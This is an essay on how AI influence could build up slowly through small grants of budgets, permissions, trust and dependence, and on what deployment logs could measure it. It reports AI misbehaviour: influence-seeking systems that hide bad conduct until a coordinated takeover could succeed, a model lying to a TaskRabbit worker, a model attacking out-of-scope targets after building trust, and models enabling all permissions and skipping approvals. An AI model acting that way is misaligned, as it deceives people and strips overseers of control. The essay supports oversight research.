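# Detecting slow accumulation of AI influence through deployment monitoring instead of pre-release tests

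## How an AI system could gain influence slowly, and two places to look for it

AI systems gain influence when people give them a budget, a password, a say in a decision, or the benefit of the doubt. Most of these grants are small and sensible, but some AI safety researchers worry about how they add up. Accumulated influence is the total money, access and trust that AI systems hold at a given time, plus people's dependence on them, across every place they are in use. In principle, it could grow with no striking event until people cannot take it back without unacceptable losses.

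A company might buy an AI agent to help with its bookkeeping. In the first month, the agent is only allowed to read invoices and enter them in the ledger. It makes few mistakes, so the finance manager lets it pay bills under $500 without asking. A year later the limit is $2,000, and the agent also chooses the supplier for office paper, then for packaging, then for freight. The clerk who used to do this has moved to another job. None of these decisions was foolish, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) even raises this gradual approach as one option when an agent's range of action is too wide to assess fully beforehand. The company would treat the agent like an apprentice and gather evidence over time that it is fit for the work. The comparison is imperfect, since nobody can punish an AI system or hold it to account.

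Now suppose that 5,000 companies do the same with the same product. Each manager sees a limit rise by $1,500. But the total that the agents could pay without human review, at one invoice each, has risen from $2.5 million to $10 million. No manager sees that total or is responsible for calculating it. The agents also run on the same model, so a fault in one is probably present in all of them.

A model is the trained program at the core of such a product. It takes in data and produces text, predictions or commands. An agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or making payments. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, adds that an agent pursues goals with little or no human oversight. A deployment is one setting in which a model is in use, so the 5,000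 companies account for 5,000 deployments. A grant is a permission, credential, budget or decision right that a person or organisation gives to an AI system.

### Christiano's scenario

The software in the bookkeeping story need not aim at anything beyond bookkeeping, and influence that nobody sought may matter just as much as influence that a system pursued. But Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), argued in Part II of *What failure looks like* (2019) that some AI systems would pursue influence. When a journalist took "influence" to mean persuasion, Christiano replied in the comments that control of the military is a central example.

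Training tries out a huge number of policies, which are rules that turn what a system observes into what it does, and it keeps and refines the ones that score well on some objective. Suppose it finds a policy that reflects a good understanding of the world and is directed at gaining influence. That policy will probably score well, because developers put high-scoring systems to use, which makes a high score a good way to gain influence. Developers cannot use the score alone to tell this policy apart from one that simply does the task.

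Christiano did not know how often training would produce an influence-seeking policy. Such policies might be common, because many different goals would give a system reason to gain influence, while the developers' intended goal is one narrow target. But training changes policies in small steps, so a model might settle into roughly the intended behaviour while it is still too crude to benefit from seeking influence. Christiano doubted that this would prevent influence-seeking for long. Once a model is sophisticated enough, if it still understands the intended goal imperfectly, becoming slightly more influence-seeking could raise its score as much as understanding the goal slightly better. Overall, he found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers made a concerted effort to prevent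 it.

At first, an influence-seeking AI system would mostly be useful and look harmless. It might sell services that earn money for itself and its owners, or give policy advice reasonable enough that people come back for more. An influence-seeking bookkeeping agent would pay the right invoices on time, as an honest one would, so this behavior would not distinguish them. Rewarding good conduct does not help much either, because if companies give more authority to agents that seem straightforward, seeming straightforward becomes the best way to get authority.

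People may not get a clear warning before AI failures become serious. Christiano expects failures, some of them bad, such as an automated corporation that makes off with the money. But people fix small failures as they appear, and if they do this well, they may never see a medium-sized one. His later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, describes how this could happen. Suppose an AI system wrecks the server it runs on, and its developers train it not to. It may learn to leave servers alone, or it may learn to avoid bad behaviour that people would catch. Both lessons fit the training equally well, and Christiano thinks it is unclear which one a model would learn. If it learns the second, people will stop seeing small attempts and will see only good behaviour until a large one would succeed.

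That moment comes when society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. Until then, people and other AI systems would stop any system that tried to take control. After that, the same systems have a reason to act, and to act at the same time. Christiano compares this to a coup, where each participant joins if enough others seem likely to. The trigger would probably be an outside shock, such as a war or a serious cyberattack. In a quieter version, military leaders give an order to a largely automated force and nothing happens.

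A reader of *What failure looks like* objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe and so would police one another. The reader compared this to world leaders, who could in principle all launch coups at once but are unlikely to. Another reader replied that something similar happened in China's warlord era, when many commanders seized power for themselves without much coordination. The first reader granted that AI systems would probably become able to coordinate in this way eventually if alignment stayed unsolved, but was quite uncertain, because it depends on factors such as the balance between attack and defence and the share of powerful systems that are aligned. The disagreement depends on common control, the degree to which many deployments would act alike because they share a model, an update or a goal, so common control is worth measuring.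 For example, five thousand copies of one bookkeeping agent are a bigger worry than the same number of agents from twenty rival developers.

Nobody has observed this scenario. Christiano called the talk's conclusions speculative and put their probability at "tens of percent". He also wrote under the essay that his median outcome is one where people solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. The experimental evidence is suggestive at best. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that a power-seeking system would need, including strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious gaps. No study gave strong grounds for thinking that its results carry over to real use.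 The review covers models only up to mid-2025, so it omits newer ones. A bigger limitation for slow accumulation is that it excludes cases in which people lose control by handing decisions over, as with the bookkeeping agent.

### What a test can measure

The first place to look for trouble is the model itself, before release. A pre-release test, also called a pre-deployment evaluation, assesses a model's abilities or behaviour before the model goes into use. Researchers who took takeover stories seriously needed something they could check, so they identified the steps at which an AI system would need a particular skill and built tests for that skill. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which Christiano co-wrote, lists nine dangerous capabilities. One is cyber-offence, which includes finding a weakness in a computer system and writing code that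 exploits it. Another is self-proliferation, which includes breaking out of the local computer, earning money and using it to rent computing power. Shevlane and colleagues also wanted tests of a model's inclinations, such as whether it seeks power or resists shutdown.

Later that year METR, a research group that tests AI models, published an early set of such tests in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), again with Christiano as a co-author. The paper broke "autonomous replication and adaptation" into four abilities: making money, turning money into computing power, installing itself on new machines, and changing course when a strategy fails. The team wrote twelve tasks, from finding a password in a file system to retraining another language model, and a person marked each attempt as complete, partially complete or not complete.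 To test the agent's ability even when it refused a task, the overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence announcing a plan and let the agent continue.

The agents of 2023 managed only the easiest tasks, but Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, showed that current models can break into deliberately vulnerable computers and set up working copies of a language model there. Meanwhile, as Air and colleagues note, Anthropic has dropped replication from the thresholds that trigger one tier of its safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release.

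Tests like these answer a definite question while the developer can still hold the model back. Nobody turned the bookkeeping agent's growing authority into such a test because the tests measure a model's abilities, and accumulated influence depends on how people are using the model at a given time. The model need not have changed during the year in which the total across the 5,000 companies rose from $2.5 million to $10 million. If it didn't, the same tests would have given the same scores in January and December. The total rose because of decisions that 5,000 finance departments made after the release.

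In symbols, let g_i(t) be what deployment i has granted by time t. The stock at time t is then

S(t) = Σ_i g_i(t),

where the sum runs over all deployments in use at that time. (Money, access, trust and dependence have no common unit, so strictly there is one such sum for each.) S rises when new deployments start or old ones widen their grants, and falls when companies withdraw them. A test before release examines the model that these deployments share. It does not observe how many there are, or any of the g_i.

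A model's ability affects its stock, because companies will grant more to a model that does better work. A jump in test scores is therefore some reason to expect the stock to grow, but it is a poor substitute for counting the stock. It is useful to know that a model can copy itself, for example, but finding out how many copies are running today requires a separate check.

The people who built pre-release tests knew the tests had limits. Shevlane and colleagues excluded "structural risks", which depend especially on how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces, reasoning that too much of the risk lies in factors outside the model. Bengio and colleagues give three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that offers the access and opportunity to do so. Researchers can at least try to test the first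 two in a laboratory, but the third consists largely of the access and permissions that people give the system.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, starts from that third condition. It describes a "state of vulnerability" in which AI systems hold, or could get for themselves, enough resources, permissions and abilities for a misaligned goal or a plain malfunction to cause loss of control. This is close to Christiano's point of no recovery, and it is a level that a stock can reach. The report recommends granting an AI system only the permissions its task requires. This is good advice for one company, but even if all 5,000 companies followed it, the total would still rise, because each increase would be necessary for some task.

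### Looking after release

The other place to look is deployment monitoring, which is any measurement of AI systems and their effects once they are in use. It relies mainly on two kinds of record. Usage telemetry is data that a running system records automatically, such as when a session began, which tools the agent called, and which payments a person approved and which went through without approval. An incident is a reported event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly did, or acted outside its instructions, as when a bookkeeping agent pays a forged invoice. In the example, telemetry could show which payments no longer wait for a person, if somebody kept the records and checked them, but there would probably be no incident reports because nothing went wrong.

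Researchers have for years called for monitoring AI systems after release. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to review each deployment continuously and to be ready to change or end it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes testing before release as still the dominant approach, and argues for audits after release because tests cannot fully anticipate how systems will behave in complex settings. These proposals are mostly about catching a system that misbehaves, but influence could accumulate without any misbehaviour, and it is not obvious who could notice it. Regulators may not be able to. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), companies can generally meet their duty under the European Union's AI Act to update risk assessments by filing periodic reports, which might not let a regulator follow what agents are doing.

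Uuk and colleagues call monitoring after release necessary but insufficient, since in the most severe cases people might be unable to detect an incident, trace its cause or recover from it. Influence that builds slowly is easier to detect in one respect, because it can leave years of records, but each record looks like ordinary business. Can the records that companies keep, or could be made to keep, show how much influence an AI system has accumulated and how fast it is growing? And can anyone tell from them that the growth has become a problem while it is still easy to reverse?

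## Four forms of influence and the record that would show each

Adding up the influence of AI systems requires deciding what to count. Spending limits are easy to total because they are all in dollars. Access, trust and dependence are harder, partly because each word has a loose everyday meaning that is close to, but not the same as, the one needed for logging.

### Money

An agent's money is the most it could commit in a set period, such as a month, to payees and in amounts it chooses, without anyone approving each payment. Funds it only processes do not count. A payroll agent that sends employees $3 million every month holds no money in this sense if people set each name and amount. A purchasing agent with a $5,000 monthly budget and a free choice of shops holds $5,000, even in a month when it buys nothing.

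The *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, or AP2, a specification for purchases by AI agents, already makes this distinction by offering two modes. In the direct mode, the user sees the final basket and price and signs for exactly that purchase. In the autonomous mode, the user signs a set of constraints in advance. The agent then assembles a purchase and signs it with its own cryptographic key, and the merchant and payment companies check that it fits the constraints. Only the autonomous mode lets the agent decide how to spend money. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the constraints a user can set, including a range of amounts, a list of allowed payees, and a total budget for a permission the agent may use more than once.

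A company that adopts such a protocol will have much of the record it needs, since the agent also gets a signed receipt for each purchase. But version 0.2 does not cover one agent passing its authority to another, so if the bookkeeping agent gives part of its budget to a purchasing agent, the company has to log that itself.

An agent's spending power can grow even when a complete list of its limits shows no increase. Suppose the bookkeeping agent may pay each of 20 approved suppliers up to $1,000 a month, so it can move $20,000. If somebody adds ten suppliers to the list, which looks like clerical work, the agent can move $30,000. According to its documentation, the payments company Dakota lets people add a payee only if the agent's total payments are also capped. Swapping one supplier for another counts as adding one, because the new supplier starts with an unspent budget. Dakota also subtracts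 scheduled payments from the budget before the money leaves.

A log of the money an agent can spend needs to record the limit per payment, the limit per payee, the overall ceiling, the list of payees, scheduled payments, and who approved each payment, if anyone did. It also needs to record the balance of every account the agent can draw on, because without an overall ceiling the balance is the only limit on total spending.

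### Access

Access is the set of permissions and credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that let software into a system) that an agent holds at a given time, whether or not it uses them. Usage telemetry is a poor guide to access because it records only what the agent does. If the agent received a key to the personnel database for one task in March and has not used it since, the key will not appear in December's tool calls, even though it still opens the database.

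People also confuse access with autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* separates the two, using "agency" for roughly what access provides. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it may run all day with nobody watching. Another agent may have many tools and still ask its user before acting. A company can limit an agent by removing tools or requiring more approvals, and it should log these two kinds of change separately.

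Permissions are hard to count because they combine. An agent that can read the finance manager's email and request password resets can get into any account whose reset link goes to that inbox, although neither permission refers to those accounts. An agent that can create accounts effectively has every permission those accounts could be given. The "state of vulnerability" that Stix and colleagues describe includes these indirect permissions too.

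In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked companies, among other things, how to give an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. The easy approach is to grant broad permissions and remove the unused ones later, but if nobody removes them, they accumulate. Booth and colleagues also want to link each agent to a particular person, so that someone is accountable for what it does.

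The log should have one line for each grant. Each line would list the agent, the system it can enter, what it may do there, who gave the permission and when, when the permission expires, whether the agent can pass it on, when the agent last used it, and when somebody withdrew it.

### Trust

Trust is the share of an agent's output that people act on without checking. It describes what people do, so surveys of attitudes are weak evidence of it. An accountant may say in a survey that AI is unreliable and still accept every ledger entry it produces. Trust can also be reasonable, since few people recheck a calculator. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks at how people use language models in practice, similarly does not treat deference as a problem in itself.

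Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models reliance as a stock that grows with use. The example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking, and a year later could not find the way alone. Let ε_t be the share of the driver's behaviour that follows the advice in round t. Then

ε_{t+1} = (1 − δ)ε_t + η(1 − ε_t),

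where η is how strongly each message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. If both stay constant, ε settles at η/(η + δ). Suppose, purely for illustration, that η is 5% a week and δ is 1%. Starting from zero, reliance reaches about 38% after ten weeks and 80% after a year, though no single week adds more than five percentage points.

Oberman calls this equation a caricature. The equation leaves out the driver who sees the recommended turn, guesses that there is traffic ahead, and takes a third route. It also measures how often people follow advice, which is broader than trust as defined here, because a careful person may check the advice and then follow it. But it gives a reason to sort the log by how long each person has used the agent. New employees start by checking everything, so in a growing company the average rate of checking could hold steady even as each person checks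 less over time.

Approval rates are ambiguous, because a manager who approves 99% of an agent's entries may have read them all and found 99% correct, or may have approved them without looking. To tell which, someone else has to recheck a random sample and estimate how many errors there were to catch. The log should hold each reviewer's approvals, edits and overrides, whether they opened the underlying document, how long they have used the agent, and the results of the rechecks.

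### Dependence

Dependence on an AI system is the money, time and function people would lose by removing it from a role it fills. This is different from heavy use. A spellchecker runs all day, but people would manage without it. An agent may run only once a month to close the books, but if no employee remembers how the accounts fit together, the company might miss its tax deadline without it.

A company can remove an agent by replacing it with a rival developer's agent or by giving the work back to people, and one may be much harder than the other. If swapping agents takes a week but nobody at the company can do the work, the company depends on AI but not on any particular developer. The log should record how hard each option would be.

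Dependence on an agent can grow even if the agent doesn't change. Oberman notes that people's unaided skills fade with disuse, and that resetting their reliance on an AI system would not bring the skills back. Dependence can also begin before the agent arrives. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers have less reason to invest in learning a task they expect AI to take over. If a company decides in spring not to train another bookkeeper, and buys an agent in autumn, its spring decision will make the agent harder to remove. The staffing record should therefore start before adoption.

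The other fields are the number of people who could take over tomorrow, when each of them last did the work by hand, how long a replacement would take and what it would cost, and the results of outage tests, in which the company turns the agent off for a day and measures how much work still gets done. These tests are disruptive, but without them the company is mostly guessing how hard it would be to remove the agent.

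### Taking influence back

Each of these four quantities is a stock, and a flow is a change in it over a period. For permissions,

S(t+1) = S(t) + G(t) − R(t) − E(t),

where G(t) is what people grant during the period, R(t) is what they revoke and E(t) is what expires. Managers mostly see G, because each request for a higher limit or a new password reaches somebody's desk. No request ever arrives to look at S.

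Expiry dates limit how many permissions an agent accumulates. An agent that gets ten new permissions a month, each lasting three months, never holds more than thirty. If the permissions do not expire, it holds 120 after a year, even if each request is reviewed just as carefully. For autonomous purchases, AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish its task.

Influence is revocable if the people who granted it would accept the consequences of withdrawing it, and entrenched if they would not. Dependence therefore affects how much the other forms matter. Two companies might both let an agent pay bills up to $2,000, but only a company with a clerk who could take over tomorrow can easily withdraw that permission. Entrenchment also depends on the time available. A company that cannot drop its agent this week may be able to do so in a year if it starts hiring now.

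The formal right to revoke can remain after the practical ability to do so is gone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes this on the scale of a civilisation, where people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence, with no realistic way to restore it. The paper adds that dependence need not end this way. For example, a hospital depends completely on electricity, but the power company does not run it.

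### Whose influence it is, and how much of it moves together

When a company lets an agent choose freight suppliers, the influence could go to the company, the developer that supplies the model, or the model itself. Asking who could change how the agent uses its authority helps to tell these cases apart. The company can rewrite the instructions. The developer can update the model, and if an update made the agents favour a freight firm that the developer owned, the influence would be the developer's. The model's own tendencies settle whatever the instructions leave open. If an accident of training made the agents favour one firm, nobody would have chosen that result, and the influence would belong to the model in the sense that its behaviour explains who gets the business.

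Better alignment would not remove this question. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit doubts that a very capable AI system would faithfully represent any one individual, because a powerful company or government will probably have built it. A log should therefore record who owns each deployment, who developed the model, which version is running, who can change its instructions, and whether the developer can update it without the owner's consent.

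The model version also helps measure common control, which determines whether ten thousand small grants amount to one large one. Suppose 10,000 agents can each pay out $2,000, with a one-in-a-thousand chance in any month of sending it all to the wrong place. The expected loss is $20,000 a month, whether or not the failures are related. If the agents fail independently, about ten fail in a typical month, and more than thirty failures are very rare. If a shared fault makes them all fail at once, there is on average no loss in 999 months out of 1,000 and a $20 million loss in the other.

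Most real cases would fall somewhere between these extremes. For n agents that each have a limit g and a chance p of failing, the standard deviation of the monthly loss, which measures how widely it varies, is

g √( n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1)ρ] ),

where ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two agents. With no correlation this comes to about $6,300. A correlation of only 0.01 makes it ten times larger, because it applies to every pair, and 10,000 agents make about 50 million pairs. The sum of all grants is thus less informative than the sum within each group of agents that share a model, an update channel or a set of instructions.

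The economist Tyler Cowen, responding to Kulveit and colleagues in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), sees no real argument that a critical mass of AI systems would collude against people. He writes that AIs in China and AIs in America seem unlikely to collude with each other. He points out that any one person would be helpless if the rest of society united against them, but that this hardly ever happens. He expects AI to have many owners and checks and balances to last.

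This is less reassuring about copies of one model, which can fail together without colluding. If a developer's update reaches 10,000 bookkeeping agents overnight, they may all change their behaviour without exchanging a message.

### Influence that systems seek and influence that people hand over

Cowen's objection also does not affect much of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because they do not assume that AI systems coordinate or seek power. They observe that economies and states serve people fairly well, and they think this is largely because both need people. About 60% of US GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. States need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, this need weakens. Governments funded by oil revenue can already be less responsive to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments funded by taxes on AI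 profits would be too.

A company that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that does not, so competition gives even managers who dislike the trend a reason to follow it. In the bookkeeping example, a firm could give the agent more authority without anyone wanting to, simply because other firms process invoices for less.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this contain only feedback that strengthens the trend. People who see their position slipping can organise and fight back, and Jedlička expects serious social conflict to redirect the process or even reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but doubt it would be enough, because the remedies can move the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on a state that no longer depends on them. This example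 shows only that one remedy could fail, and Jedlička's objection seems right as a warning against extrapolating from today's trends. The objection also matters for record-keeping, because a log that records new grants in detail but withdrawals carelessly would not show the resistance if it came.

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts much of the mechanism but predicts a different result. If AI systems do what their owners want, the income they produce goes to those owners, who are people. AI systems might earn wages, but competition could push these down to the cost of the computers they run on, and governments could tax the rest. So Davidson expects a few people to gain a great deal of power while most others lose theirs. He guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from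 misaligned AI. He also thinks handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be very good, and refusing to could be a grave mistake.

In the comments, a reply from Kulveit's side argued that formal power can stop being real power. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king no longer has much say in it. Another reader answered that English kings did not lose power slowly and unnoticed, since Charles I was beheaded and James II was overthrown. Commenters also disagreed about property rights, which hold only while a state enforces them. A defender of the paper noted that someone who loses their savings but can still work will not starve, while a pensioner who loses a pension might.

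The history of kings suggests that large transfers of power tend to be conspicuous, which is mildly encouraging for anyone trying to notice one. But Davidson and Kulveit both describe futures in which AI systems control a great deal of money, and they differ on whether the owners could still redirect it or take it back. A record of spending limits alone would not show this difference, so the log also has to include who owns the money and how hard it would be to remove the AI systems.

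Davidson also suggests leaving the problem until later, because a gradual process gives people time to understand it and respond. That is reasonable only if somebody is measuring AI influence as it grows. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures including the share of GDP that AI produces, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and "the scale of unsupervised AI spending", which is close to the total of the log's money column across all deployments. They leave open how to distinguish AI that adds to people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence.

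The influence-seeking policies in *What failure looks like* would leave many of the same records, because they too would mostly be useful. A behaviour is influence-seeking if training selects it, or a system chooses it, because it increases the system's own influence, even if there is no grand plan. In Oberman's example, an AI system is rewarded only for the user's approval. In each round it can give the most helpful answer, or a slightly worse one that makes the user more reliant. The worse answer lowers approval by 0.1 units in that round. It also raises reliance by up to 0.01, which raises approval by up to 0.01 units in every later round, because reliant users rate the same answers more highly.

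If the system values each round 5% less than the one before, fourteen later rounds return about 0.097 units and fifteen return about 0.102. So the best policy builds reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but not in sessions of fifteen. The reward is the same in both cases. Only the length of the relationship differs, and the company that deploys the system may set that length. The log should therefore include how long an agent's sessions last and how much it remembers between them.

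The record should also include who proposed each grant. If managers keep offering the agent a wider role, people are handing influence over. Repeated requests from the agent deserve a closer look, though they may be good advice. This field would miss an influence-seeking agent that did excellent work and never asked for a wider role.

### A year of the bookkeeping agent

The record below uses invented figures for one company. Month 0 is when the finance manager first lets the agent pay bills alone.

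| | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Money** | | | |
| Largest bill it can pay without approval | $500 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Monthly limit per supplier | $1,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Approved suppliers | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Most it could pay in a month | $20,000 | $60,000 | $180,000 |
| **Access** | | | |
| Permissions held | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Permissions unused for 90 days | 0 | 1 | 4 |
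| Permissions with no expiry date | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| **Trust** | | | |
| Entries the reviewer opened before approving | 95% | 70% | 20% |
| Entries the reviewer corrected | 4.5% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Entries with errors before review, from a recheck | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| **Dependence** | | | |
| Staff who could take over tomorrow | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Invoices cleared in a one-day outage test | 90% | 60% | 15% |
| Time to return the work to people | 1 day | 3 weeks | 4 months |
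| Time to switch to another developer's agent | 1 week | 3 weeks | 6 weeks |
| **Control** | | | |
| Model version | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Who proposed the latest increase | Manager | Manager | Agent |

The limit on a single bill quadrupled, and that is the number the manager is most likely to remember. The amount the agent could pay in a month rose ninefold, because the supplier list also grew.

The correction rate also fell ninefold, mostly because the reviewer caught a smaller share of the errors. That share fell from about nine in ten to one in six, while the recheck found that the agent's error rate fell only from 5% to 3%. Without the recheck, the lower correction rate could be mistaken for a great improvement in the agent's work.

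Taking the work back would have taken the manager a day at month 0, but would take four months at month 12. Switching to another developer would take six weeks, but an AI system would still handle the invoices. The developer has also replaced version 1 with version 2, so the permissions the company gave to a model it had watched for months now belong to one it has barely seen. If all 5,000 companies had this record, their agents could pay out $900 million in a month, up from $100 million a year earlier.

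## Why tests before release cannot observe accumulation

Several researchers think that tests before release miss the slow effects of AI, but they disagree about how badly. Skumanich and Kim (2026), in *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, write that such tests rarely reveal effects on people's agency and on institutions. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, call harms that build up over months "undetectable in principle" when developers score a model's outputs against fixed rules before release. The difference matters because accumulated influence involves both effects that developers miss by running too few tests and effects that do not exist yet, and more tests can help only with the first.

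### A total that does not exist yet

After a developer releases a bookkeeping model, 50 companies might buy it and keep its payment limit at $500, or 5,000 companies might buy it and raise the limit to $2,000. The developer's tests before release would have the same results in both cases, because the cases differ only in what happens afterwards. So no number of those tests would let the developer calculate the total that the agents could pay out.

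One response is to run longer tests. In Vending-Bench, a test from Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. It orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee, and its score depends on how much money it ends up with. Anthropic (2026) ran this test on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June, and found that the model did best at high reasoning effort rather than at maximum.

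Vending-Bench tests whether an agent can run a business sensibly for a long time. The final balance also measures one form of influence, since the agent can spend that money as it likes. But the agent controls the business from the first day, and nobody decides during the test whether to expand or reduce its authority. The test therefore can't show influence growing as it did for the bookkeeping agent, whose manager kept expanding its authority.

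A tester could add the missing managers by having language models play 5,000 of them, each deciding every month whether to raise the limit. This might be useful for comparing conditions. It could show, for example, that limits rise much faster when managers see only the correction rate. But the tester has to choose how much the managers raise the limits. If they raise them by 5% a month, the total grows by about 80% in a year, and if they raise them by 10%, it more than triples. Only records from real companies can show which rate is closer to what managers actually do.

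Long simulations with many participants are also hard to build. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists very long sessions and scenarios with several agents among the blind spots of the company's main behavioural test. This difficulty is practical, and developers will probably reduce it.

### Permissions that people have not yet granted

A developer's assessment of a model can change while the model stays the same. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small number of partners and released Fable 5 to everyone, with extra safeguards. Anthropic concluded that it had to consider two more routes to serious harm for the general release because of who would be using the model. A misaligned model could undermine research at other large AI developers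 or decisions inside major governments.

Developers can partly predict what customers will let a new model do by looking at how they used the previous one. If companies let last year's agent pay bills up to $2,000, they will probably let its successor do so too. Developers should make more forecasts like this, but they need deployment monitoring to record what companies allowed the earlier agent to do.

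The forecast is also difficult because people respond to the test results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes deliberately tricky workplace tests with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Without instructions on when to ask for approval, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of the relevant tests, compared with 38.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. With the instructions that users get by default, the figures were 4.3% and 7.4%. A finance manager who reads these results has a good reason to raise the agent's limit.

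Suppose the chance of a bad payment in real use falls by the same factor as in the first comparison, about 5.6, and the manager responds by letting the agent pay out nine times as much. If losses scale with the amount the agent can pay, the expected loss is now 1.6 times what it was. The test correctly showed that the model was safer, but this result helped persuade the manager to give the agent more influence, which the test could not measure.

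### Ability as a ceiling

Another defence of pre-release tests is that nobody needs to forecast grants if the model could not gain much influence even if it tried. In early 2023, before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose testing team later became METR, check whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. The team concluded from preliminary experiments that GPT-4 was ineffective at this. In one exercise, the model got a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have poor eyesight.

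METR's 2023 tasks made this kind of test more systematic, and for a while the results were reassuring. They no longer are, because models in tests by Air and colleagues have copied themselves. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra at the highest level of its cyber-offence scale, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

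Some limits on what models can do remain. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's view that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, probably cannot fully automate the company's AI research. But a developer arguing that its model will not seize resources now has to rely mostly on the model's inclinations and on safeguards.

A low ceiling would not have settled the matter anyway. Write the influence that an AI system holds as

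S = T + H,

where T is what the system took for itself and H is what people handed to it. A test of whether a model can steal money or copy itself puts a limit on T. It puts no limit on H, which depends on how much people have and how much of it they are willing to hand over. A credit-scoring formula has no ability to acquire anything, but lenders let it influence who gets a mortgage.

Ability limits H to some extent, because people will not hand much to a system that does bad work, but the relevant ability is skill at the assigned work rather than at hacking. The bookkeeping agent earned its higher limit by entering invoices correctly, and would have earned it even if it had failed every hacking test. Tests of bookkeeping skill would be more relevant, but they would not give a firm upper bound on H either, because people sometimes trust a system more than its work deserves, as the bookkeeping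 agent's reviewer did.

Anthropic's thinking has moved in this direction. The first of its two threat models for autonomous AI concerns systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. These systems could do great harm with only a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Anthropic judged that this threat model applies to Mythos 5. Testers can measure a system's capacity for subterfuge before release, but the reliance and access develop as customers use it.

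### Good service and the first steps

If an influence-seeking agent and an honest one produce identical transcripts, a tester who sees only the transcripts cannot tell them apart, and more transcripts of the same kind do not help. The tester has to find a situation in which the two would behave differently, or examine something other than behaviour.

A test of GPT-6 Astra illustrates the difficulty. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, gave Astra simulated security challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. OpenAI reports that the model sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise. Its methods included building trust through legitimate contributions to a simulated open-source project before trying to get malicious code accepted. A reviewer who looked only at the early contributions would have seen useful work. The institute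 counted 60 cases of out-of-scope attacks in 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and 2 in 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

Developers also test directly for an inclination to seek power. Anthropic runs about 4,100 sessions in which one model puts another into simulated scenarios and a judge model scores the result on several dozen measures. Some measures concern influence, such as whether the model explores the limits of its permissions without a task-related reason, skips a required human approval, or acts to preserve itself. Mythos 5.1 was slightly more willing than Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, to bypass approvals, but it explored the limits of its permissions slightly less. Anthropic took this pattern as weak evidence that the model was overeager to finish tasks rather than seeking control for its own sake.

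This useful distinction might be hard to make by monitoring after release. The scores are less useful for estimating how much power-seeking to expect. Anthropic values them mainly for comparing models, because the absolute numbers depend on which scenarios the testers chose.

Tests can also catch some of the small, early steps towards more access. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with GPT-6 Astra in place of the original model, and its monitor flagged 34 of the replays for severe misbehaviour. In one, the user wanted an hourly helper that would fix failing code checks. Astra turned on every action available to the helper in the chat, code and task systems, turned off the requirement to approve each action, and scheduled the helper to run.

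A step passes these tests if it stays within the rules. The bookkeeping agent's manager removed the requirement for approval, so acting without approval broke no rule. A model that accepts each wider role and does the work well will pass all of these tests, whether or not it has a further aim.

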